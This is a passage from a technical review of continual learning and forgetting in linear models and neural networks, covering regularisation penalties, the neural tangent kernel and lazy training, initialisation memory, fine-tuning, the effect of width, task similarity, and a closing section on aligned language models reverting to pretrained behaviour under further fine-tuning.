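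(10 × ln 1,000) / (1,000 × ln 10) ≈ 0.03

to get the learning rate for 1,000 tasks. This shortcut drops ln Γ, which is unknown in practice. If Γ were 10, the right factor would be 0.02, and if Γ were very large it would approach 0.01. The January paper on penalties prefers the simpler rule of multiplying λ by 100, which corresponds to 0.01, because the unknown terms may dominate the logarithm. In the table above, the best penalty rises by a factor of 38 between 10 and 1,000 tasks, close to the factor of 33 that the 0.03 rule implies.

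With the learning rate set this way, the step budget's error matches that of the best penalty to within a difference of order 1/k. The part of the error that tuning can reduce is of order ln k/k, so the two methods become equivalent only slowly as the sequence gets longer. The step budget needs much less computation to reach this error.

In a simulation with 80 weights, 50 examples per task and 20 steps per task, the tuned penalty and the tuned step budget gave the same error, and the best learning rate followed the formula. Karpel and Soudry then used MNIST with the two classes from the earlier penalty experiments, 10 steps per task and Gaussian noise in the labels. The best learning rate again fell like ln k/k for both a linear model and a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, whether there was one teacher or many. The network was small and the tasks differed only in their noise and teachers,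 so the experiment is weak evidence about networks that learn unrelated tasks.

### When the best step does not shrink

Averaging over many tasks makes sense if the teachers scatter around a fixed point. Karpel and Soudry also studied teachers that follow a wave,

teacher of task i = A + sin(2πfi) · B

where A and B are fixed vectors and f is the frequency. They measured the error on tasks at the same point in the wave as the latest task. In their simulations, the best learning rate stayed above zero even in the limit of infinitely many tasks.

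A learning rate that shrinks toward zero would make the weights settle near A, so the model would miss the part of each task that comes from B. A larger learning rate lets the weights follow the wave but adds more noise from each task. The right amount of movement therefore depends on whether old tasks still help predict the next one. If customers' preferences shift with the seasons, for example, a learner that gradually stops updating will end up with a year-round average.

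### Sparse teachers and penalties that differ between weights

The penalties described so far treat every weight alike. Elastic weight consolidation (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017) instead gives each weight its own penalty, based on how strongly that weight affects predictions on earlier tasks. This requires storing one extra number per weight. In practice, uniform penalties often do about as well, as Levinstein and colleagues and Karpel and Soudry point out.

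Karpel and Soudry worked out when a uniform penalty is the best of all penalties that can differ from weight to weight. For a single teacher, the condition is that every true weight is equally far from its starting value. When only a few weights need to change, a uniform penalty can be arbitrarily worse than one that varies. Suppose a model has 100 weights, only 5 of them start at the wrong value, and the first task has 20 noiseless examples. A uniform penalty spreads the correction over all 100 weights and leaves at least 80% of the initial error on average. A penalty that is close to zero on the 5 weights and heavy on the others leaves almost no error, because 20 equations are enough to determine 5 unknowns.

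They confirmed the difference on MNIST images with two artificial linear teachers. One had 100 weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0, and the other had every weight set to 1. Separate penalties for each weight gave a much lower error with the sparse teacher and no improvement with the uniform one. But they computed the best penalties from a formula that contains the true weights, which a real learner does not know, so the experiment shows how much such penalties could help without giving a practical way to find them.

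In *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime*, Karpel, Evron and colleagues (2026) look for a penalty that can exploit sparsity without this knowledge. They study logistic regression with a single noisy teacher, where the best uniform penalty again grows like k/ln k. The excess error falls like ln k/k, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate, but it barely changes with the teacher's sparsity.

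The obvious alternative is to penalise the sum of absolute changes, Σ|wᵢ − wₜ₋₁,ᵢ|. If a fraction s of the true weights is nonzero, the error after a fixed number of tasks is of order s·ln(1/s), so it vanishes as the teacher gets sparser. But as tasks accumulate, the error can fall no faster than 1/ln²k. Their own proposal penalises each weight by

|wᵢ| / (aᵢ + ε)

where aᵢ is the size of the previous weight if the new one has the same sign, and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small positive constant. It favours keeping the weights that are already in use, much like the implicit penalty in fine-tuned diagonal networks. A weighted version of the usual squared penalty on the trainable weights of a two-layer diagonal network produces it. The error after a fixed number of tasks is then proportional to s, without the logarithm. For sparse teachers it falls much faster over moderately long sequences, but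 a bias remains that makes it less suitable for very long ones.

### Storing a full matrix

With enough memory, a learner can keep everything it needs from earlier tasks. For the squared loss, the total loss on those tasks is a quadratic function of the weights. If wₜ₋₁ minimises it, moving to w raises it by exactly

½(w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ H (w − wₜ₋₁)

where H is the sum of XᵀX over the earlier tasks. Using this expression as the penalty on task t therefore gives weights that minimise the loss on all the tasks together. In the example with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), H penalises only the first weight. Training on task 2 leaves that weight at 1 and raises the second to 1, so the model fits both tasks.

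The drawback is that H has d² entries, so a model with a million weights needs a table of a trillion numbers, or half that if the learner uses H's symmetry. When the earlier tasks have fewer examples than the model has weights, a smaller table can hold the same information, but it can be as large as the stored inputs.

Per-weight penalties keep only the diagonal of H, so they lose information about how weights work together. Suppose that task 1 has the single input (0.6, 0.8). Moving the weights by 1 along this input raises the squared loss by 1, while moving them by 1 in the perpendicular direction leaves it unchanged. A diagonal penalty predicts increases of 0.54 and 0.46, so it penalises the harmless move almost as much as the harmful one.

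The full matrix also handles tasks that no single weight vector can fit. *PMF-CL* (Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu, 2026) shows that a learner can recover the joint training solution for conflicting linear regression tasks, whatever order they arrive in, using memory of order d² that does not grow with the number of tasks. When tasks conflict, some forgetting is unavoidable. If one task requires 0.6·w₁ + 0.8·w₂ = 1 and another requires 2, joint training with equal weight on both gives 1.5, with a squared loss of 0.25 on each. For other losses, the method replaces each task's loss with a quadratic function that lies above it, and the guarantee on forgetting is only as tight as that replacement.

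## Do neural networks stay tied to their starting weights?

The nearest-solution theorem does not apply directly to neural networks because they are not linear in their weights. It applies approximately when training moves the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. Whether this happens depends on the network's width, the scale of its output and the training recipe. Standard recipes for image classifiers can entirely erase the effect of the starting scale, but fine-tuning often leaves a pretrained model's weights close to where they began.

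### A network as a linear model around its start

Write f(x, w) for the output of a network with weights w on an input x. For weights close to the start w₀, calculus gives a first-order approximation:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x, w₀) gives how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the output on x. It depends on w₀ but not on w, so it stays fixed during training. The right-hand side is therefore a linear model in w, with one fixed feature per weight, although the network can still be a complicated function of its input x.

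The results for linear regression therefore carry over to this linearised model. Put the gradients for the training examples in the rows of a matrix J, which replaces X. Gradient descent on the squared loss then ends at

w∞ = w₀ + J⁺(y − f(X, w₀))

which is the point nearest to w₀ among all the weights at which the linearised model fits the data.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by an input weight, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies what remains by an output weight. The first unit has input weight 1 and output weight 2, and the second has input weight −1 and output weight 3. A positive input activates only the first unit and a negative input only the second, so the output is 2 for x = 1 and 3 for x = −1.

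Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 2.2. The gradient is (2, 1) for the first unit's two weights and zero for the second unit's. The shortest correction is 0.2/5 × (2, 1) = (0.08, 0.04), which moves the first unit's weights to 1.08 and 2.04. The real network then outputs 2.203, so the approximation is off by 0.003. If the label is 4, the correction is ten times as long and moves the weights to 1.8 and 2.4. The real output is then 4.32, so the error is 0.32, a hundred times as large.

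With label 4, gradient flow on the real network ends at an exact fit, with weights of 1.665 and 2.402. This endpoint is 0.777 from the starting weights, compared with 0.776 for the nearest exact fit. The nearest-solution rule is therefore almost right here, even though the linear approximation to the output is not very accurate.

### The starting network's own output

The dot product of two gradients at w₀ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018:

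K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w₀)·∇f(x′, w₀)

It measures how much a small gradient step on one input changes the output on another. After training, the linearised model's output on a new input x′ is

f(x′, w₀) + K(x′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f(X, w₀))

The second term carries the corrections on the training examples over to the new input. If the new input's gradient is perpendicular to all the training gradients, this term is zero and the output is the same as the starting network's. In the example, K(−1, 1) is 0, so the output for x = −1 stays at 3 whatever label the network learns for x = 1. This unchanged output corresponds to Pw₀, the part of the starting weights that training does not change.

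Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, treat the starting function as a prior guess that the data correct. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the formula above is its best estimate after seeing noiseless labels. A randomly initialised network has a random prior guess, so two runs on the same data can disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

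Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss replaces K(X, X) in the formula by K(X, X) + λI. A Gaussian process makes the same change when the labels contain noise of variance λ. In the example K(1, 1) is 5, so with λ = 5 training closes only half the gap between the output and the label, and a label of 4 raises the output from 2 to 3. The penalty leaves the output for x = −1 unchanged.

Their method for replacing the random guess subtracts the starting network's output and adds any function m(x) that the user prefers:

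f(x, w) − f(x, w₀) + m(x)

The gradients are the same as before, so only the starting function changes, but the user must store the starting weights as well as the current ones. One experiment used two wave-shaped functions that shared their slowest component. A network trained on the first function served as m for the second. The test error was lower than with a guess of zero at every dataset size, most of all with 20 or fewer examples. This is a small synthetic test, but it shows that a good starting function can substitute for data.

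### When training stays lazy

Researchers say a network is in the lazy regime when it trains like its linearisation. The best-known condition for this is large width. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the random start, the total distance the weights move stays below a constant that does not grow with width. For example, two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, so a total movement of 1 means a typical change of 0.001 per weight, while the weights start at a size of around 1. The gap between the network's outputs and those of the linearised model shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not grow with training time. The theorem covers training with or without the penalty. In experiments on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets, the gap also shrank as the networks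 got wider.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that essentially any model, whatever its width, can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor. Suppose we subtract the two-unit network's starting outputs from its outputs and multiply the result by α. To reach a label of 2 with α = 1, the output before scaling must rise by 2, and the linearised solution gives a real output of 2.32. With α = 10, it must rise by only 0.2, and the real output is 2.03. They also found that a two-layer network trains lazily if its random starting weights are large.

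In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the solution nearest its starting weights and takes a nearly direct path there. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) that similar properties hold for a broad class of nonlinear models.

Networks that leave the lazy regime are in the feature-learning regime, where their gradients change substantially during training. The kernel adapts to the task, so the network can then need far fewer examples if the starting kernel suits the task badly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), even infinitely wide networks can learn features if they are scaled differently as they grow, and these networks can outperform lazy ones.

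The word "lazy" is disputed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that earlier work looked only at single hidden units, and that a hidden layer as a whole keeps changing however wide it is. Small changes in each unit can add up to a substantial change in the layer. If each of 10,000 units changes by 0.01, the squared changes add up to 1, and a million units that each change by 0.001 give the same total. This doesn't affect the formula for the output, but the hidden layers may be learning more than the name suggests.

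### How long the start matters in ordinary training

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how the scale of the starting weights affects the test accuracy of image classifiers. They multiplied the random starting weights by a factor between 0.1 and 2.5 and then trained the network. Their measure, initialisation memory, is the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across these scales.

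The main experiment trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a network with 6.6 million weights, on CIFAR10. It covered 25 scales, five optimisers, five batch sizes (the number of images per gradient step) and ten random seeds. Every run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data, with an initial learning rate of 0.001 that decayed over time.

With plain SGD and batches of 128, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every starting scale. Their average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. With the optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon, the spread was between 4.0 and 4.7 points.

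Das and colleagues then varied the SGD recipe. They argue that time should be measured by the accumulated strength of whatever erases the influence of the starting weights, rather than by the number of epochs. For the noise in SGD, this forgetting time is the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. The table lists their runs without weight decay in order of forgetting time, ignoring learning-rate decay.

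| Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Forgetting time | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls almost steadily down the table, although the recipes differ greatly. Training for longer at a low learning rate has little effect because forgetting time depends on the square of the learning rate. To match the forgetting time of 4.7 with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, a run would need almost two million epochs. But a high learning rate alone is not a good way to make a network forget its starting weights, because the networks in the last row fitted only about 91% of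 their training images and none scored above 82% on test images.

Weight decay works much better. Its forgetting time is the decay strength λ times the sum of the learning rates. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, the spread was 23.8 points without decay, 17.4 points at a forgetting time of 0.94, and 0.9 points at 4.7. These figures are close to what a linear model would suggest. In a linear model, weight decay multiplies the null-space part of the starting weights by exp(−forgetting time), which leaves 39% of it at 0.94 and 0.9% at 4.7.

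The standard recipe for these networks combines a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random changes to the training images. With batches of 128, it reached 94.2% accuracy, the best in the study, from both the smallest and the largest starting scale. So the settings that help a network generalise also removed the effect of the starting scale.

### Why the recipes differ

Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a network that multiplies two weights, a and b, much like the first hidden unit in the earlier example. Gradient flow keeps b² − a² constant. That unit starts with weights 1 and 2, so the difference is 3, and it is still 3 when training ends with weights 1.665 and 2.402. The starting weights therefore determine which of the many pairs with a product of 4 the network reaches.

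As in diagonal networks, gradient descent with a finite step size slowly shrinks the difference that gradient flow conserves. Each step multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product, so the effect is proportional to η². Weight decay multiplies the difference by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, whatever the gradient is, so its effect is proportional to η.

Adam also changes the difference between the squared weights in proportion to η, but does not always shrink it. Adam moves both weights by about the same amount, so from 1 and 2 it reaches roughly 1.56 and 2.56, and the difference grows from 3 to about 4.1. Unlike gradient flow, Adam does not preserve the difference in this model. Experiments found that Adam makes the starting scale nearly irrelevant in ResNets, but the two-weight model does not predict this.

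The networks' normalisation layers may account for part of the spread. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs, so multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 25 does not change what the layer computes, but it makes the gradient 25 times smaller. The weight vector is also 25 times longer, so a step of the same size turns it only a twenty-fifth as much. Together, these effects make each SGD step change the direction of the weights 625 times less. SGD with a large starting scale may therefore produce something like lazy training, in which the network fits the labels without learning good features.

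The experiment measures sensitivity to the starting scale, not how far the weights move. Two networks with different random starts could reach the same accuracy and still end at very different weights, each related to its own start. Das and colleagues tested only ResNets on CIFAR10, not language models or fine-tuning. In deeper versions with 56 and 110 layers, the spread for batches of 128 was still above 20 points, but many of those networks failed to fit their training data at large scales. They describe the forgetting times as organising principles rather than theorems.

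### Fine-tuning near a pretrained model

The starting weights matter more in fine-tuning, because they hold what the model learned in pretraining. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, where w₀ is the pretrained weights. They prove that the distance from w₀ is then at most a constant divided by λ. Without the penalty, their bound on the distance grows in proportion to training time.

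They also bound the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearisation, but this bound is weak. Because their proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearised model trained without it, the bound grows with training time, and a stronger penalty does not bring it to zero. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues apply the penalty to both models and prove that the gap does not grow with training time, but only for very wide networks with random starting weights.

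The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, and LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The tasks were to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearisation.

| λ | CoLA: distance from start | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance from start | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
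|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty keeps both the weights and the outputs closer to the linear model, with little loss of accuracy up to λ = 10. The table fully supports this for the weights but only partly for the outputs. On SST-2, penalties of 0.1 and 1 made the output gap larger than it was with no penalty. A penalty of 50 made the weight distance almost nine times smaller but reduced the output gap by only 39%, and it lowered accuracy on both tasks.

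The penalty in these experiments is also weaker than the formula suggests, because it acts only when moving the weights back toward their starting values would, to first order, also lower the loss on the new task. This helps explain why accuracy holds up so well, and the results may not apply to a penalty that acts at every step.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to predict the results of fine-tuning from the condition number of the starting kernel, which they computed from 32 examples. The condition number is roughly the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Harder tasks tended to have larger condition numbers, but the measure was much less informative within one task. On Yelp reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which layers they trained, while accuracy stayed at 88.2%.

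Their theory covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, a squared loss and gradient descent, but the experiments used cross-entropy loss and AdamW. Malladi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning without a penalty doesn't always behave linearly. For reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) hypothesises that training stays lazy and close to the pretrained weights. If so, such training should work well on tasks that already suit the pretrained model's kernel and badly on others.

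### Close weights do not mean close behaviour

In a very wide network, each weight barely moves during training, yet the outputs on the training data go from their starting values to the labels. A small change in the weights can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. The weights can also move far without changing the function. For example, if the incoming weight of a ReLU unit without a bias changes from 1 to 0.1 and its outgoing weight changes from 2 to 20, the network moves a distance of about 18 but still computes the same function.

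The kernel determines which outputs change. When the two-unit network learns a label of 4 for x = 1, its output for x = 2 also doubles, from 4 to 8, but its output for x = −1 does not change. Both results come from the same weight change, so the distance between the old and new weights is not enough to predict which outputs will change.

To find out whether a fine-tuned model keeps its old behaviour, researchers must compare its outputs with the pretrained model's on inputs unrelated to the new task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured accuracy on the new task and compared the fine-tuned model with its linearisation. Their results are evidence that the weights stay close to their starting values, but not that the model keeps its earlier abilities.

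### Weight decay is not a pull toward the start

Weight decay penalises distance from zero, so it can pull a model away from its pretrained weights. In the earlier linear model that starts at (2, 0), a penalty on distance from the start with λ = 0.01 leads to (1.881, −0.158), while weight decay of the same strength leads to (0.594, 0.792).

Both models fit the training example to within 1%. For the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6), the first still predicts 1.6, but the second predicts 0. If an earlier task had taught the model to answer 1.6, weight decay would have erased that knowledge even though no new data contradicted it.

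Weight decay gradually erases the part of the starting weights that the training data doesn't affect. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies that part by 0.995, so it takes about 920 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size. Fine-tuning usually uses much smaller learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and the same decay, 10,000 steps of decay shrink the weights by only 0.2%, although this affects every weight, including those that the new task never uses.

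With LoRA, weight decay pulls the model back toward its pretrained weights instead of away from them. The pretrained weights are frozen and do not decay, and the product of the added matrices starts at zero. Weight decay on the added matrices shrinks that product back toward zero.

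## Do neural networks forget as the linear theory predicts?

Neural networks forget only partly as the linear theory predicts. Widening a network reduces forgetting mainly when the extra width makes training lazier, and it may not help if the network trains to high accuracy on every task. As predicted, tasks of intermediate similarity tend to interfere the most, though not always for the same reason as in linear regression. Fine-tuned language models drift back toward their pretrained behaviour when training continues. This is consistent with the linear theory, but the experiments so far do not identify the cause.

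### Wider networks after short training

In a linear model, extra weights reduce forgetting if they make the second task's inputs nearly perpendicular to the first's. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained networks for five epochs per task on two benchmarks. Rotated MNIST has five tasks that show the same handwritten digits turned by 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees. Split CIFAR-100 has 20 tasks with five image classes each. They measured forgetting as the drop from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end of the sequence, averaged over all tasks but the last.

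Mirzadeh and colleagues found that widening the hidden layers from 32 to 2,048 units cut forgetting on Rotated MNIST from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. On Split CIFAR-100, giving a convolutional network eight times as many channels cut forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks learned each new task at least as well, so they didn't forget less simply because they had learned less. Adding layers instead of width had no benefit or made forgetting worse. The gradients of different tasks also came closer to perpendicular as the networks widened, which fits the linear explanation.

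Goldfarb and Hand saw a similar benefit on ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, the pixel-shuffling benchmark that their linear model imitates. Widening two hidden layers from 400 to 3,600 units and training with plain SGD recovered a significant fraction of the accuracy that elastic weight consolidation, the method with a separate penalty for each weight, gained over plain SGD. Networks of this kind hardly forget with only two permuted tasks, so the experiment needed more than the two tasks that their linear theorem covers.

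In *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, Guha and Lakshman (2024) extended the range of widths to 65,536 units. They used rotated versions of four image collections, including house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), again with five tasks and five epochs per task. The next table compares the narrowest and widest networks. "Accuracy when learned" is the average accuracy on each task directly after training on it.

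| Experiment | Width | Forgetting, points | Accuracy when learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, Rotated MNIST | 32 → 2,048 | 36.9 → 26.7 | 95.5% → 96.6% |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues, Split CIFAR-100 | 1× → 8× | 37.3 → 29.4 | 81.1% → 87.5% |
| Guha and Lakshman, Rotated MNIST | 32 → 65,536 | 37.7 → 26.7 | 93.0% → 95.6% |
| Guha and Lakshman, Rotated Fashion MNIST | 32 → 65,536 | 46.0 → 44.6 | 82.1% → 85.5% |
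| Guha and Lakshman, Rotated SVHN, convolutional | 1× → 20× | 43.8 → 40.1 | 92.6% → 90.7% |
| Guha and Lakshman, Rotated GTSRB, convolutional | 1× → 20× | 45.6 → 40.9 | 89.4% → 94.0% |

Widening the network reduced forgetting much less on some datasets than on others. In plain feed-forward networks on SVHN, extra width made little difference with one hidden layer and increased forgetting with two or three. On Rotated MNIST, each doubling up to 32,768 units reduced forgetting by about one point, and the last doubling did not reduce it at all. Each added unit therefore helped less as the network got wider.

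Guha and Lakshman explain the trend by assuming that the distance a layer moves during a new task, relative to its size, shrinks like a power of the width. They have not proved this, but it fitted their measurements with an exponent of 0.31 on Rotated MNIST and 0.12 on Rotated Fashion MNIST. Over the whole range of widths, those exponents would shrink the relative distance by factors of about 11 and 2.5, respectively, but forgetting fell by only 29% and 3%. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because their theorem bounds the change in the network's outputs rather than the loss of accuracy, but staying closer to the previous task's weights clearly did little to reduce forgetting.

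The linear theory doesn't imply that forgetting will vanish here. A digit rotated by 22.5 degrees still overlaps with the original, and the kernel between two such inputs settles at a fixed value above zero as the network widens. Random pixel shuffles leave much less overlap, which may be why width seemed to help more on Permuted MNIST.

### Training to high accuracy

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, each split into tasks with different classes. Wider networks forgot less when trained for only five epochs per task, but with 50 epochs per task, forgetting no longer fell with width.

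They also measured how far the weights moved over the whole sequence, relative to the length of the starting weight vector. In a two-layer network on Rotated MNIST, this relative distance approached zero as the width grew, as expected in the lazy regime. In the convolutional networks it stayed large, even at widths greater than those used in practice. These networks were not in the lazy regime, so the linear theory's prediction about width need not hold for them.

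Wenger and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of width after five epochs to the way researchers measure forgetting. Their wider networks learned each task less well, and a network with a lower peak has less accuracy to lose. This can't explain the benefit in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments, where the wider networks had the higher accuracy when they learned each task. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the best training settings for each width, whereas Wenger and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for all their convolutional networks.

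### Feature learning decides whether width helps

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues reconciled much of this in *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) by controlling width and laziness separately. They divided the network's output by a number proportional to γ₀ and adjusted the learning rate to match. A γ₀ close to 0 scales the output up, which makes training lazy, while a γ₀ of 1 gives strong feature learning at any width. To avoid the problem with peaks, they measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy.

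On CIFAR-10 split into tasks, widening a residual network reduced forgetting under the standard scaling, in which wider networks are automatically lazier. When the scaling kept feature learning constant, width made no difference. Graldi and colleagues also repeated Wenger and colleagues' experiment and found that long training with reasonably large learning rates changes the kernel more, which takes the networks further from the lazy regime. So width probably didn't help the 50-epoch networks because they were learning features.

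For squared loss and very small steps, the following equation holds whether or not training is lazy:

rate of change of the loss on task 1 = −Σ e₁(x) · K(x, x′) · e₂(x′)

The sum runs over every pair of an old example x and a new example x′. The errors e₁ and e₂ are the labels minus the outputs, and K is the neural tangent kernel at that moment. In the one-example linear formula, forgetting likewise depends on the overlap between the inputs and on the gap between the new label and the current prediction. But in a network that learns features, K changes during training on task 2, and so does the overlap with task 1.

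Forgetting stayed low until γ₀ reached a threshold, then rose sharply, as did the amount by which the hidden layers changed. Very lazy networks learn each task badly, so average accuracy was highest at an intermediate γ₀ of about 0.1. This value was the same for narrow and wide networks, and a simulation of an infinitely wide two-layer network on 30 MNIST images gave a consistent result. Part of the sharp rise may come from the learning rate, which Graldi and colleagues raised in proportion to γ₀². They note that other researchers found this rule too aggressive for networks that learn features strongly.

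Feature learning was less harmful when the tasks had more in common. With TinyImageNet split into five tasks of 40 classes each, forgetting fell again once γ₀ passed a certain point. The features from the first task were useful for the later ones, so the network hardly changed them and became lazy on its own. Wider networks then forgot less and reached higher final accuracy. This agrees with a 2022 study by Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, in which larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained. The linear theory should therefore describe fine-tuning a large pretrained model better than it describes training on a sequence of tasks from random weights.

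### Is intermediate similarity the worst?

Early experiments gave seemingly conflicting results about how task similarity affects forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained a network to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, either two animals or two objects, and then trained it on another pair. It forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In another experiment, the first task had four classes, two animals and two objects, and the second had two classes of one kind. This time, the network forgot more about the classes similar to the new ones. For example, training on two new objects hurt its performance on the old objects more than on the old animals.

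Their explanation is that similarity depends on how the network represents the images. A network trained only on animals has not been trained to represent objects differently, so its representations of the first task and any second task are somewhat alike, and the less similar second task causes more forgetting. A network trained to separate animals from objects represents them so differently that training on one barely affects the other. To test this, they added a third category, "other", to the first task and filled it with images from the remaining classes. This trained the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less. They also blended the first task's images with new ones in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity.

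They support this with a model in which only the last layer keeps learning during the second task. This is linear regression on fixed features, so forgetting again depends on an overlap and the error on the new task. The simplification is reasonable for their networks, because most of the forgetting happened in the layers nearest the output. Resetting those layers to their values after task 1 restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of layers nearest the input did not.

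Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak in two-layer networks that do learn features. Their network has two hidden units and learns from two teachers in turn, each with one hidden unit. It keeps separate output weights for each task and has enough units to imitate both teachers exactly, so forgetting is avoidable in principle. They derived equations for the error during training that become exact as the number of inputs grows, and these closely matched a simulation with 10,000 inputs. Forgetting was greatest when the angle between the teachers' input weights was intermediate.

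Forgetting in Lee and colleagues' network peaks when the two teachers are moderately similar. This looks like the linear result, but the cause must be different, because both tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution and only the teachers differ. In the Gaussian linear model with different teachers, a more similar second teacher always causes less forgetting. The peak probably comes from the network's hidden units, since the network can learn a very different second teacher using a unit it did not need for the first. Similarity between the teachers' output weights affected forgetting differently from similarity between their input weights, so a single measure of task similarity can't predict how much a network will forget.

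Goldfarb and colleagues' linear model predicts that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only with heavy overparameterisation. They tested this on a fully connected network with partly shuffled images and report the same interaction between similarity and the number of weights. Graldi and colleagues also shuffled varying portions of the MNIST images, using a network 4,096 units wide. Heavy forgetting set in with less feature learning when the tasks were less similar. For values of γ₀ near the threshold, forgetting therefore gets steadily worse as tasks become less similar, with no peak in the middle. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its review of the evidence for a peak on the studies by Ramasesh and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, both of which used small tasks and two-task sequences.

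### Language models that revert to pretrained behaviour

In the linear theory, a second task undoes part of the first when its labels agree with the starting model's outputs. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes something similar in language models. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then align it, which means fine-tuning it to behave as they want, for example to refuse harmful requests. Ji and colleagues found that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to its behaviour after pretraining, which they call elasticity. They observed this tendency in models of several types and sizes, and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

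Ji and colleagues explain elasticity with a theory of data compression. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on their work, the pretraining data far outweigh the alignment data and so have a much stronger influence on the model's behaviour. The theory also predicts a "rebound", in which more deeply aligned models revert faster. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more examples of good behaviour did better at first but got worse faster when they were then trained on bad examples.

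The other candidate explanation is that alignment changes the weights only a little, so a little more training can change them back. The two-unit network from the previous section shows that some of these effects can occur without a large pretraining set or a force that pulls toward the starting weights. Suppose that "alignment" raises the network's output for x = 1 from 2 to 4 and its output for x = 2 from 4 to 8. We then train it further on only x = 2, with the original answer of 4. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of the first unit's weights, and the only positive weights with that difference and the right product are the original 1 and 2. The network therefore returns exactly to its starting weights, and its answer for x = 1 goes back to 2, although the further training never included x = 1.

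The same network also rebounds. If alignment raises the output for x = 1 to 6 instead of 4, the output starts to fall 2.9 times as fast in further training, because the error is twice as large and the larger weights make the output more sensitive to each weight change. But the output of the more strongly aligned network never drops below that of the other. If a more strongly aligned language model behaved worse than a lightly aligned one after the same further training, this mechanism could not explain it.

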